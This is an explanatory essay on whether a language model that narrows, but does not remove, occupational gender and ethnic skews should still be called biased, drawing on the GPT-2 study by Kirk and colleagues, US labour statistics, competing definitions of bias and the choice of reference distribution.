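# When a language model narrows occupational stereotypes without removing them: does the remaining skew count as bias?

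## What it means for a model to narrow an occupational skew

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. When asked to write about workers, it tends to make some occupations mostly female and others mostly male, and to link ethnic groups with particular jobs. Such an unequal split is called an occupational skew. Workforces and text collections have skews too. For example, women made up 88.9% of registered nurses in the United States in 2019.

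Whether a skew is narrow or wide depends on the reference distribution it is compared with, which may be labour statistics, the text a model learned from, people's stereotypes, or equal shares (50% women and 50% men in every occupation). Suppose a model writes about nurses and makes 80% of them women. Compared with the 2019 workforce, the model has narrowed the skew, because most of its nurses are still women but the split is closer to even. Researchers disagree about what to call such a result, which could be seen as mild bias or as a partial correction of an unequal labour market.

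### How a model comes to link groups with jobs

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that came next. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities reflect patterns in the text, including patterns in who does what work. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, the trained model will favour "she" in the same place, even if nobody wrote a rule to that effect or a hostile sentence.

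Openly stereotyped language is only one source of bias in a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds implicitly biased wording, the way texts frame a subject, and a shortage of text that represents some cultures well. It also points out that developers' filters for good-quality text can favour what outsiders write about a group over what its members write. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that gender bias encoded in a language model carries over into the tasks that people later build on it.

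This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further stages, together called post-training, in which they train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers. Post-training can change a skew that the base model had. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, it can also reduce a range of possible outputs to a few, making a group appear one-dimensional, which is especially harmful to groups that people have long portrayed that way.

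### Representational harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes early work on fairness in machine learning as focused mostly on allocational harm, in which members of a social group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing. A model that invents a female nurse does not deny anyone a job, and any harm from systems that return text or pictures comes from influencing what people believe about a group and so the group's standing in society. The paper calls this representational harm, a term it takes from Barocas and colleagues (2017). One of its examples is an image search for "doctor" that returned more men than women.

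*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) states that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm but can also be damaging in itself. A recruiter who has read a thousand stories about female receptionists and male engineers may judge applicants by those stereotypes, but on this view the stories are objectionable even if no recruiter reads them.

Definitions of harm differ on whether a portrayal must have an effect to count as harmful. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* requires only that someone "is represented or referred to in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating, or unfair way" because of their identity. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) requires that the output help entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. The difference matters for any study that counts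 job titles, because such a count can establish that a portrayal follows a stereotype but not that it changed readers' beliefs or anyone's prospects.

### What the US labour statistics record

Researchers who compare a model with the real workforce often use occupational figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). These figures come from the *Current Population Survey*, a household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the BLS. Interviewers reach 50,000 to 60,000 households a month, in person or by telephone, according to *Technical Info*, a data guide from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

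Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, a civilian aged 16 or over counts as employed after at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. Housework and volunteering do not count. A person with two jobs appears once, under the job with the longer usual hours. Respondents identify their race and, separately, whether they are Hispanic or Latino, so the race and ethnicity columns overlap and do not add up to 100%.

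The Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Employed persons by detailed occupation* for 2019 lists women as 47.0% of the 157.5 million people employed. They were 93.2% of secretaries and administrative assistants and 71.3% of waiters and waitresses, but 2.8% of carpenters and 2.7% of plumbers and pipefitters. Women were still about 47% of employed people in 2025, according to the Bureau's later totals, although that year's average lacks October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

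These numbers show who holds which job. They do not show how the division came about or whether they are a fitting standard for a model's output.

### The GPT-2 study

The question of the narrowed skew became clear in 2021, when *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared a language model's output with the 2019 BLS table. The model was the small version of GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters. It was already old, and it is tiny by current standards, but it was the most downloaded text generator on HuggingFace, a popular site for sharing models, with 526,000 downloads in May 2021. The researchers wanted to know what a non-expert would get from it with the default settings.

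The authors gave GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence and let it supply the job. The simplest prompts were "The man works as a ..." and "The woman works as a ...". Others added an ethnicity, a religion, a sexuality or a political affiliation, which made 28 prompts in all, each run 7,000 times. Another 200 prompts replaced the description with a popular first name from one of five world regions, and the authors ran each of these 1,000 times, bringing the total to 396,000 completions. They then used software to pick out the job titles and dropped the sentences where it found none, which were 10.6% of those with descriptions and 19.6% of those with names.

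The jobs followed familiar lines. GPT-2 produced male plumbers, truck drivers, mechanics and software engineers, and female babysitters, maids and social workers. Only three of the more frequent jobs (writer, reporter and sales representative) came out roughly even. On this evidence alone most readers would call the model biased. Kirk and colleagues went on to ask how the pattern compared with the division of labour in the real workforce, and distinguished three possible outcomes. Taking a job that women dominate, GPT-2 might

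- give women more than their true share, and so exaggerate the skew,
- match their true share, and so inherit it, or
- give them less than their true share, and so correct for it.

To find out, they took the 50 jobs that GPT-2 mentioned most and found counterparts in the BLS table for 44. They found none for clerk, technician, consultant, contractor, translator or prostitute. The last omission is significant because it excludes one of the most demeaning associations in the output from the comparison. More than 90% of the people GPT-2 described as prostitutes were women, and the job was among the five most frequent for Black women, at 5%.

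The figures also needed rescaling. The authors had run as many prompts for "man" as for "woman", so GPT-2's imaginary workforce was half female, whereas the real one was 47% female. They therefore multiplied each group's figures by its real share divided by its share of the prompts:

- women: 0.47 / 0.50 = 0.94
- men: 0.53 / 0.50 = 1.06

A job that GPT-2 had split evenly thus entered the comparison as 47% female. Without this step, GPT-2 would have seemed to favour women slightly across all jobs, because the researchers had asked about women more often than their share of the workforce warranted.

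### A narrower split within jobs

After rescaling, GPT-2's output was less segregated by gender than the workforce. On average, it overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they are under 25% of workers and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where they are over 75%.

The shift was small, and the skew persisted, meaning that its pattern survived the change in size. With an extra 8.7 points, an occupation that is 3% female in reality would be about 12% female in GPT-2's text, which is still overwhelmingly male. The order of occupations by share of women also largely survived. Kirk and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of jobs in the model's output with their order in reality. It runs from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair agrees. GPT-2 scored 0.628, which means that about 81% of the pairs were in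 the right order, leaving ties aside.

Several jobs were exceptions. GPT-2 gave women more than their already large share of social workers and models, and less than their share of couriers, bus drivers and photographers. Photographers are the clearest exception, because 49.3% of real photographers are women, so GPT-2 introduced a skew where the workforce had almost none. The paper describes the overall fit as close, but its mean squared error for women, 0.0238, corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points per job.

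The 6.5-point figure should be treated with more caution than the 8.7-point figure. The published formula multiplies each group's share by that group's factor, but includes no step to bring the shares of women and men back to a total of 100%. If the comparison used the formula as published, a job that GPT-2 gave only to women would have been counted as 94% female, and rescaling alone would explain most of the shortfall in female-dominated jobs. If the shares were rebalanced afterwards, rescaling would explain closer to two points. The result for male-dominated jobs holds either way, because rescaling lowers women's share there too, and GPT-2's share was still higher than the workforce's.

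The evidence for ethnicity is weaker. The BLS table doesn't give women's share of each job within each ethnic group, so the researchers assumed it was the same in every group. They report very small errors for Asian and Black workers, but small errors are to be expected when the shares themselves are small. Asian women, for example, are about 3% of the workforce. The most common jobs match less well. The researchers estimated that software developer was the most common occupation among Asian men in the United States, at 11%, but GPT-2's five most frequent jobs for Asian men were waiter, security guard, manager, janitor and chef.

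### A wider skew across jobs

The comparison so far has covered who does a given job. Kirk and colleagues also looked at which jobs the members of a given group do, and here GPT-2 exaggerated the real pattern.

| | GPT-2 | US workforce, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Women: five most common jobs | waitress 14%, nurse 11%, maid 6%, receptionist 5%, teacher 5% | teacher 4%, nurse 4%, secretary or assistant 3%, cashier 3%, manager 3% |
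| Women: combined share | 41% | 17% |
| Men: five most common jobs | security guard 8%, manager 5%, waiter 4%, janitor 4%, mechanic 3% | manager 4%, truck driver 4%, construction labourer 2%, retail sales supervisor 2%, labourer or material mover 2% |
| Men: combined share | 24% | 14% |

Occupational clustering is the concentration of a group in a few jobs. GPT-2 overstated it for both sexes, but much more for women, whose top five jobs accounted for well over twice their real share of women's employment. (The paper's text gives the real top-five share for men as 10%, but the entries in its table add up to 14%.) Eight jobs covered half of the women GPT-2 described, compared with 16 for men.

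A language model can narrow the gender split within a job while exaggerating the share of women who hold it. GPT-2, for example, described 11% of women as nurses, while about 4% of working women in the United States are nurses. If it also described 2% of men as nurses, a sample of 100 women and 100 men would include 13 nurses, 11 of them women, or 85%. That female majority is smaller than in real hospitals, even though the share of women who are nurses is nearly three times the real one. A test that measures only the split within each job would record an improvement.

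Some of the clustering may come from the method. "Waitress" is a word for women only, and the statistics leave out work in the home and the informal sector, much of which women do. The excess clustering remained, however, when the comparison was limited to job categories that GPT-2 and the BLS had in common. The same prompts produced even stronger clustering in XLNet, the second most downloaded text generator at the time. Its top five jobs covered 54% of women and 32% of men, and more than a quarter of the women were maids. The study also reports how each of XLNet's more frequent jobs divided between women and men, but it does not compare those shares with the US figures, so its evidence for narrowing comes from GPT-2 alone.

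Kirk and colleagues regarded the clustering as the more serious fault, because how often the model assigns women the same few jobs could reinforce the idea that only certain jobs suit them. They did not see the association between women and secretarial work as a problem in itself, since women do hold most secretarial jobs.

### What should a model learn?

The authors suggested, but did not test, that GPT-2 came out less segregated than the society that wrote its training text because people tend to write about what is unusual. If everyone expects nurses to be women, a male nurse is more likely to appear in a newspaper article or a social media post, so the training text may contain a larger share of these "exceptional cases" than the workforce does. If so, the apparent correction was already in the slanted text, and GPT-2 faithfully reproduced it.

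GPT-2 is an older model with no post-training, and some newer models go past equal shares and skew in the opposite direction. The study's closing question still applies to them. Kirk and colleagues thought it clear that a model should not exaggerate the segregation of the labour market. They were unsure whether it should reflect that segregation or correct for it, and therefore how to judge a model that does a little of each.

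One answer is that a narrowed skew is still bias, because the model still assigns jobs by sex or ethnicity along stereotyped lines, and having a smaller skew than the workforce does not excuse this. The other is that the model is correcting an inequality that exists in the world and in the data, and that critics who call it biased are blaming it for the part it has not yet removed.

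## Deciding whether bias is a yes-or-no property or a matter of degree

The claim that a narrowed skew is still bias is easiest to defend if bias is something a model either has or lacks. It then rests on a short argument:

1. A model is biased if it systematically ties social groups to occupations.
2. A model with a narrowed skew systematically ties social groups to occupations.
3. Therefore, a model with a narrowed skew is biased.

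The argument is reconstructed from published definitions of bias, which were written for other purposes and which their authors did not combine in this way. Researchers often leave such reasoning unstated. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that many studies assume some desirable criterion, such as that a model's output should not depend on the group named in the prompt, without stating the values behind it.

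The word "systematically" excludes isolated cases, such as one story about a female nurse, but covers a link between women and nursing that recurs across thousands of stories. Step 2 can therefore be checked by measurement, and it is hard to dispute for GPT-2, whose skews persisted across thousands of completions. Since the conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2, anyone who rejects it has to reject the definition in step 1.

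That definition is categorical, because any tie of the right kind makes a model biased, however weak the tie is. Under a graded definition, a stronger tie would make a model more biased, so a model that portrayed 60% of nurses as women would be less biased than one that portrayed 95% as women.

### Which published definitions ignore size

The closest match to step 1 is a definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment includes representation, so the definition covers stories about imaginary workers as well as decisions about real ones. The difference does not have to be unfair or reach a minimum size to count as bias.

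Because this definition is so broad, calling a system biased does not in itself criticise it. ISO/IEC use "fairness" and "unfairness" for a system's effects on people, and state that bias can have positive, neutral or negative effects. Their positive example is a hiring system whose developers build in a preference for one gender to compensate for its past underrepresentation in the profession. By this definition, both GPT-2's output and a deliberate adjustment in favour of the underrepresented group are biased. A critic objecting to GPT-2 must also show an unfair effect, such as the reinforcement of a stereotype, which ISO/IEC list separately.

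*A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses almost the same definition but reaches a much harsher conclusion. It defines social bias as a model's assumption that a person has a certain characteristic because of the group they belong to, again with no condition about size or harm. It also treats a fair model and an unbiased one as the same thing, so any such assumption makes the model unfair. This definition is hard to apply to frequencies, because a model that writes 55 female nurses and 45 male ones has not obviously assumed anything about what nurses are like.

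Other definitions ignore the size of a difference but add another condition. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, so whether a difference counts depends on its origin, not its size. Many occupational skews probably meet this condition, because employers and laws long kept women out of certain trades, but counting job titles cannot establish that. GPT-2's skew toward male photographers is harder to classify, because the real occupation is almost evenly split between men and women and the source of the model's skew is unknown.

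Definitions more commonly require harm or unfairness. *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as a systematic prejudice that harms certain groups, through misrepresentation or through discrimination in access to resources. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early and influential account, calls a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, by denying people something good, or assigning them something undesirable, on unreasonable grounds. A story about a female nurse does not obviously do either. Someone using this definition to call a model biased would have to argue that the portrayal itself wrongs women, or that it leads to decisions that do.

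Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, offer less support for step 1 than their frequent citation might suggest. They do not propose a definition of bias. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, often because the researchers were concerned with how well a system performed. They also found that 21% named unfair allocation of resources or opportunities among their motivations, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process" and ask researchers to say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Step 1 does not include any of this. They do agree with the argument that representational harms are harmful in their own right.

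Even the named categories of representational harm fit a narrowed skew imperfectly. Blodgett and colleagues and Gallegos and colleagues both describe stereotyping as *negative* generalisation. That clearly covers GPT-2's tendency to describe Black women as prostitutes, but less clearly covers describing women as nurses, unless the harm is the suggestion that women are suited to little else. Both also list misrepresentation, which they explain in terms of the distribution of groups in a population. If that means the real population of nurses, a model that makes 80% of its nurses women when the true figure is 88.9% misrepresents them by including too many men, and the fault would lie in the narrowing rather than the remaining skew.

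### Bias as departure from a norm

That reversal is less puzzling if something can be biased only relative to a standard. Danks and London (2017) take this view in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, defining bias as "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

Danks and London use occupations as their example. Women were 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both occupations are statistically biased relative to the population as a whole. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be, and on facts beyond the percentages. They add that the two figures may not be equally informative, because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not against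 men. A shortage of women is therefore more likely to point to discrimination than a shortage of men.

If 80% of the nurses a model generates are women, that share is 30 percentage points above an equal split and 8.9 points below women's share of the 2019 US nursing workforce. The model is therefore biased towards women by the first standard and towards men by the second. Danks and London describe a case with the same structure, in which developers train a system for allocating healthcare on data that show the distribution they want instead of the existing one. They deliberately introduce a statistical bias so that the system will meet a moral standard for being unbiased.

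Under this definition, bias is both a yes-or-no property and a matter of degree. Any systematic deviation from the standard is bias, and a larger deviation is more bias.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly develops a related account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). According to Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which may be moral, practical or about how to form beliefs. He also recognises a sense that implies no criticism, as when people call a coin biased because it departs from the even chances of a fair coin. In that sense, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is more biased than one that lands heads 55% of the time.

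Kelly thinks that many biases violate a requirement to treat like cases alike. This gives step 1 some of the justification it lacks. "The man works as" and "The woman works as" differ only in the person's sex, so if sex is irrelevant to the task, a model that completes them differently treats like cases differently. A small difference violates the requirement just as a large one does. But if the task is to imitate the US workforce, sex is relevant, and completing the two prompts identically would be a mistake.

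Critics have questioned whether systematic departure from a norm is enough for bias. One counterexample, from a critical review of Kelly's book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is a basketball referee who consistently misapplies one rule to both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically but seems incompetent, not biased. This counterexample does not affect step 1, which concerns only patterns that distinguish between groups. A language model would resemble the referee if it wrote about far too many waiters but made them male and female equally often.

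Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" can ever be a neutral term. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against a non-pejorative sense, and Kelly defends his position in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). This matters here because ISO/IEC define the word neutrally, while most readers of a headline about a biased model will take it as an accusation. If Berker is right, ISO/IEC have given an ordinary word a technical meaning, and a critic who shows that a model is biased in that sense has not yet shown that it is biased in the ordinary, pejorative one.

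Johnson defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence would fit several. In her example, three evaluators reject a woman's application to study mathematics. The first openly believes that women are worse at logical thinking. The second professes equality but finds the applicant somehow unsuitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past students. All three go from the applicant's sex to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, and for Johnson that shared function makes each of them biased. On this account, a language model can be biased without having an opinion about women, and the size of its skew doesn't affect whether it is biased. But some biases are useful, such as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, so a further theory is needed to separate the harmful ones from the rest.

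### Rules with a threshold

A threshold definition tolerates small differences and objects to large ones. Gallegos and colleagues use one for group fairness, which they distinguish from bias. Given some measure *M* of a model's outputs for each group, the model is fair if, for any two groups *G* and *G′*,

|*M*(*G*) − *M*(*G′*)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable difference. *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models* has a similar condition. Either source therefore lets a model with a small enough skew count as fair even if the skew meets its definition of social bias. The formula leaves open what to measure and how large ε should be, and Gallegos and colleagues describe the choice of measure as subjective and dependent on context. They also warn that equality between broad groups can hide inequality within them. A model could divide its domestic workers evenly between women and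 men and still make nearly all the women Latina.

Employment law has a well-known numerical threshold. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure works against that group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 38 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, and agencies would generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. If the employer hired 42 women, the figure would be 84%, and agencies generally would not.

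The threshold is not a strict cutoff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The rule is therefore a guide to evidence, and passing it does not show that an employer's procedure is free of bias. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, set out plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule. The National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for final action on one part of the plan, and no final rule had been issued at the time of its report. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that such plans do not themselves change the law.

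The four-fifths rule does not apply to fiction about nurses, but its arithmetic shows what a threshold would do to the argument. Suppose a model writes about equal numbers of women and men overall. Within any one occupation, the ratio between the groups' selection rates is then the ratio between their shares. If the smaller share is *s*, the occupation passes when

*s* / (1 − *s*) ≥ 0.8, which means *s* ≥ 0.444.

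Any occupation between 44.4% and 55.6% female would pass. Nurses at 80% female would fail, with a ratio of 0.25, and so would an occupation that GPT-2 made 12% female where the real figure is 3%, with a ratio of about 0.14. A critic of GPT-2 could therefore replace the categorical definition with this fairly generous tolerance around equal shares and still find the model biased in most of the occupations that people argue about. Whether bias is a yes-or-no property matters mainly for models that come close to equality.

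The choice of reference distribution makes a much bigger difference. If a tolerance of ten percentage points were measured from the workforce's shares instead of from equal shares, both occupations would be accepted, because 80% is 8.9 points from the real figure for nurses and 12% is nine points from 3%. The table applies the main definitions to the model that makes 80% of its nurses women.

| Definition | Verdict on the model | What a critic would have to establish |
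|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Biased, with no verdict on fairness | The pattern in the outputs |
| *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* | Biased and therefore unfair, if the pattern amounts to an assumption | The pattern, and that it reflects an assumption about women |
| Gallegos and colleagues, social bias | Biased if the skew has its origin in unequal power | The pattern and its history |
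| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Biased if the pattern discriminates unfairly | The pattern and the wrong it does |
| Danks and London | Biased towards women against equal shares, towards men against the workforce | Which standard applies |
| Group fairness with a tolerance | Unfair if the difference exceeds ε | The right measure and the right ε |

### "Bent" and "tall"

People can agree on a model's numbers and still disagree about whether to call it biased, and a distinction from linguistics helps to explain why. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, studied adjectives for properties that come in degrees. Some of these, such as "tall" and "expensive", apply only when the degree exceeds a standard set by the context. For example, whether the Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive depends on the comparison, because it cost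 little for a space mission but a great deal compared with other things called Pathfinder, such as cars and mountain bikes.

"Bent" works differently. A rod is bent if it has any bend at all, however bent rods usually are. Kennedy and McNally show the difference by testing which denials are contradictory. Someone can say without contradiction that Sam is not tall although his height is normal for his age. But someone who says that their hands are not wet although there is some water on them contradicts themselves, because "wet" works like "bent".

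The linguists did not apply their analysis to "biased", so this is only an illustration. Step 1 treats the word like "bent". On that reading, it is contradictory to say that a model is unbiased but slightly prefers men for engineering jobs, and a model with a narrowed skew is still biased, just as a partly straightened rod is still bent. A defender of the model may instead be using the word like "tall", and mean that the model is not biased *for a language model*, or not biased compared with the workforce. Both uses are intelligible, but on the comparative one, the same model would become biased without any change in its output if other developers released models with much narrower skews. A buyer choosing between products may accept that, but it is a poor way to decide whether a text's portrayal of women is objectionable.

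English usage does not determine which meaning of "bias" researchers should adopt. The comparison with "bent" is also limited, because everyone agrees on what a straight rod is but not on what an unbiased model would produce, which is largely what the dispute over narrowed skews is about.

### Can the argument rank a better model above a worse one?

Suppose one model makes 55% of its nurses women and another makes 95% women. Step 1 gives both the same label. An objector might conclude that the definition is useless to anyone choosing between them and gives developers no credit for an improvement.

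A yes-or-no label can coexist with a measure of degree. Two rods can both be bent while one is more bent than the other. Kennedy and McNally found that adjectives like "bent" take comparatives, and that the comparative even implies the plain adjective: if the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet. If "biased" works the same way, a critic could call two models biased and also report that the second is more severely skewed. This would also explain why "less biased than the workforce" does not settle whether a model is biased. The phrase implies that the workforce is biased, but it would be equally true of a model with no skew.

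This answers the objection, but if nearly every model is biased under step 1, a buyer learns very little from the label "biased" and has to rely on the measure of severity. That measure may not produce a single ranking. GPT-2 narrowed the gender split within many occupations but crowded women into fewer of them, and whether that is better or worse overall is a further judgement. The word "debiased" can also mislead. Gallegos and colleagues warn that they follow earlier work in using it for the output of any technique meant to reduce bias, whether or not the technique succeeded.

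### Can anyone confirm exact equality?

If even the smallest association between gender and occupation makes a model biased, then only a model with exactly equal shares of women and men is unbiased. No finite sample can confirm that the shares are exactly equal. A model that produces 500 women in 1,000 stories might have a true rate of 50%, 49% or 51.3%. The yes-or-no definition therefore seems to set a standard that no developer could show they had met.

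But the argument requires only evidence that gender and occupation are linked, which is much easier to get than evidence that they aren't. Similarly, a doctor can more easily confirm that a patient has a fever than that the patient's temperature is exactly normal. Kirk and colleagues ran each of their descriptive prompts 7,000 times, and chance cannot plausibly explain the resulting gap between women and men among GPT-2's nurses or mechanics.

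Ordinary speech also tolerates some imprecision. People say "The theater is empty tonight" when a few seats are taken, and Kennedy and McNally suggest that the sentence is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the speaker's purposes. Similarly, a researcher could call a model whose nurses are 50.4% female unbiased, and readers would understand that the remaining difference was too small to care about.

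The objection still requires a change to step 1. With enough samples, researchers can detect a skew of a fraction of a percentage point, and a strictly categorical definition would put it in the same category as GPT-2's skew. Few people would want to hold back a model over a difference that small. The four-fifths rule's exception for smaller differences avoids this problem by requiring practical as well as statistical significance, and a definition of bias needs a similar requirement. Setting a minimum size for the skew means the definition is no longer purely categorical, although the minimum can be low.

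Replacing the categorical definition with a threshold would not remove the difficulty with samples, because any rule applied to a sample needs an allowance for chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated hiring from groups that did not differ in the underlying population. The rule often signalled adverse impact anyway, because chance differences between samples pushed the ratio of the groups' hiring rates below 80%.

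### Does the argument assume equal shares?

The strongest objection is that the definition in Step 1 contains a norm. It counts every systematic tie between a group and an occupation as bias, so an unbiased model would have to distribute occupations without regard to group. People who think a model should reflect the workforce have no reason to accept that definition. To them, a model that makes 88.9% of its American nurses women is accurate.

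Gallegos and colleagues state both norms formally. Under *equal social group associations*, a neutral word *w*, such as an occupation, is equally likely for every group:

*P*(*w* | *G*) = *P*(*w* | *G′*).

Under *replicated distributions*, a word's probability for each group equals its probability in a reference dataset *D*:

*P*(*w* | *G*) = *P*<sub>D</sub>(*w* | *G*).

A model can both match the reference data and have equal associations only if *P*<sub>D</sub>(*w* | *G*) = *P*<sub>D</sub>(*w* | *G′*), that is, if the reference data are themselves equal. US employment data are not, so a model compared against them must fail at least one of the two requirements.

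A narrowed skew lies between equal shares and the workforce's shares, so it meets neither norm. In a sense, the argument's conclusion still holds despite the objection, since the model departs systematically from whichever norm a reader prefers. But a reader who accepts equal shares will object that too many of the nurses are still women, while one who accepts the workforce's shares will object that too few are. The slogan "a narrowed skew is still bias" applies only to the first complaint, which depends on taking equal shares, or something near them, as the norm.

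A critic could try to do without that norm by changing step 1 to say that a model is biased if it links groups to occupations in a way that reinforces a harmful stereotype. This definition is closer to what Blodgett and colleagues ask for, and it no longer counts every difference from equality as bias. But step 2 would then need evidence of harm as well as a pattern in the outputs, and evidence that the harm remains after the skew has narrowed. Counting the carpenters in a text can't show whether a text in which 12% of them are women reinforces the stereotype of the male carpenter or weakens it by showing readers more female carpenters than they expect.

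The alternative is to state the norm openly and defend it. With that change, and with an allowance for trivial differences, the argument becomes:

1. For a given use, a model is biased if its outputs depart systematically, and by more than a negligible amount, from the distribution appropriate to that use.
2. For this use, the appropriate distribution is equal shares.
3. A model with a narrowed skew departs systematically, and by more than a negligible amount, from equal shares.
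4. Therefore, the model is biased for this use.

Under the revised argument, whether a model is biased depends on what it is used for. A writer who asks for a story about a nurse and an economist who asks for a simulated sample of American nurses may need different distributions, so the same output could be biased for the writer but not for the economist. Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which requires reasons for choosing one reference distribution over another.

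People who praise a narrowed skew as a correction have less basis for rejecting the revised argument than they may think. If the workforce's shares were the right standard, moving away from them would be an error. The move is a correction only if the right distribution is closer to equality than the workforce's shares are. If that distribution is equal shares, a model that has moved only part of the way is still biased by the same standard that makes the move an improvement.

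## Choosing the distribution to compare outputs with

Besides the workforce and equal shares, an evaluator can compare a model's outputs with its training text or with what people believe, and each reference can lead to a different verdict. In an invented example, women hold 20% of kiln inspector jobs and make up 15% of the kiln inspectors in the model's training text. People guess, on average, that women hold 25% of the jobs. When users ask the model for stories about kiln inspectors, 35% of the characters are women.

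| Reference distribution | Women | Model's gap | Verdict | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 20% | +15 points | Inaccurate, or a partial correction of the labour market | Do the stories resemble real employment? |
| Training text | 15% | +20 points | More women than the model's source material | What did the model change in what it learned? |
| People's estimates | 25% | +10 points | Less stereotyped than public belief | Will readers find what they already expect? |
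| Equal shares | 50% | −15 points | Biased towards men | Does the job title alone make the model favour one gender? |

The share of women in the stories is as far from their share of the workforce as it is from half, so critics who want accuracy and critics who want equality would report errors of the same size but ask for opposite changes. The same stories would be accurate in a country where women held 35% of these jobs. An evaluator who picks the reference after seeing the outputs can therefore reach almost any verdict, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

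### The workforce and equal shares

Labour statistics are public, come from outside the model and cover hundreds of occupations. They are the natural reference if readers will take the outputs as information about who does a job. An equal split between men and women needs no data and stays the same across countries and years, but comparing outputs with it doesn't show how they differ from the actual workforce. If women make up 35% of the outputs for an occupation, that is 15 points short of equality whether they hold 2% or 34% of the real jobs.

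Equal shares are also awkward for ethnic groups, because the groups differ greatly in size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*, Asian workers made up 7.6% of people employed outside agriculture in 2025 and Black workers 12.9%. A model that divided every occupation evenly among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers would give Asian workers more than three times their share of employment. A more sensible distribution would give each group the same share of every occupation as it has of employment overall.

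*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) reports both comparisons for ten models. The *normative* score measures agreement with equal shares, and the *descriptive* score measures agreement with official statistics from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Despite the name "bias score", a higher number means closer agreement. The researchers combined each occupation with 28 gendered words, such as "she" or "the brother", and six phrases for having a job, then hid the gendered word and recorded the probability each model assigned to it.

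They counted an occupation as balanced if each gender made up 45% to 55% of it, and as male- or female-dominated otherwise. By this rule, the kiln inspectors would fail the normative comparison, because women's 35% share in the stories is outside the balanced range, but pass the descriptive one, because the job is male-dominated in both the stories and the workforce. Sorting occupations into only three classes therefore makes the model count as accurate and hides that it narrowed the skew.

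Normative scores ran from 0% to 18.55%, and descriptive scores from 34.10% to 48.88%. The breakdown by class casts doubt on Touileb and colleagues' view that most of the descriptive scores were adequate. Both sizes of RoBERTa, an English model, scored 42.81% against the US figures, and every match was a female-dominated occupation. The most likely explanation is that RoBERTa favoured women for nearly every job, and that 42.81% is simply the proportion of female-dominated jobs on the list. The larger version of BERT had the best score on that list, only six points higher. The two French models matched the figures only for male-dominated occupations. A descriptive score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every job.

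These older models filled in hidden words and did not hold conversations, so their scores are out of date. Separating the two questions is still useful.

### What labour statistics leave out

A national table describes only one of the countries where a language may be spoken. The larger BERT had a descriptive score of 48.88% against US statistics but 40.43% against British ones. Some of that difference comes from the occupation lists, since the British list had 3,325 occupations and the American list had 314. Touileb and colleagues warn against ranking models across countries.

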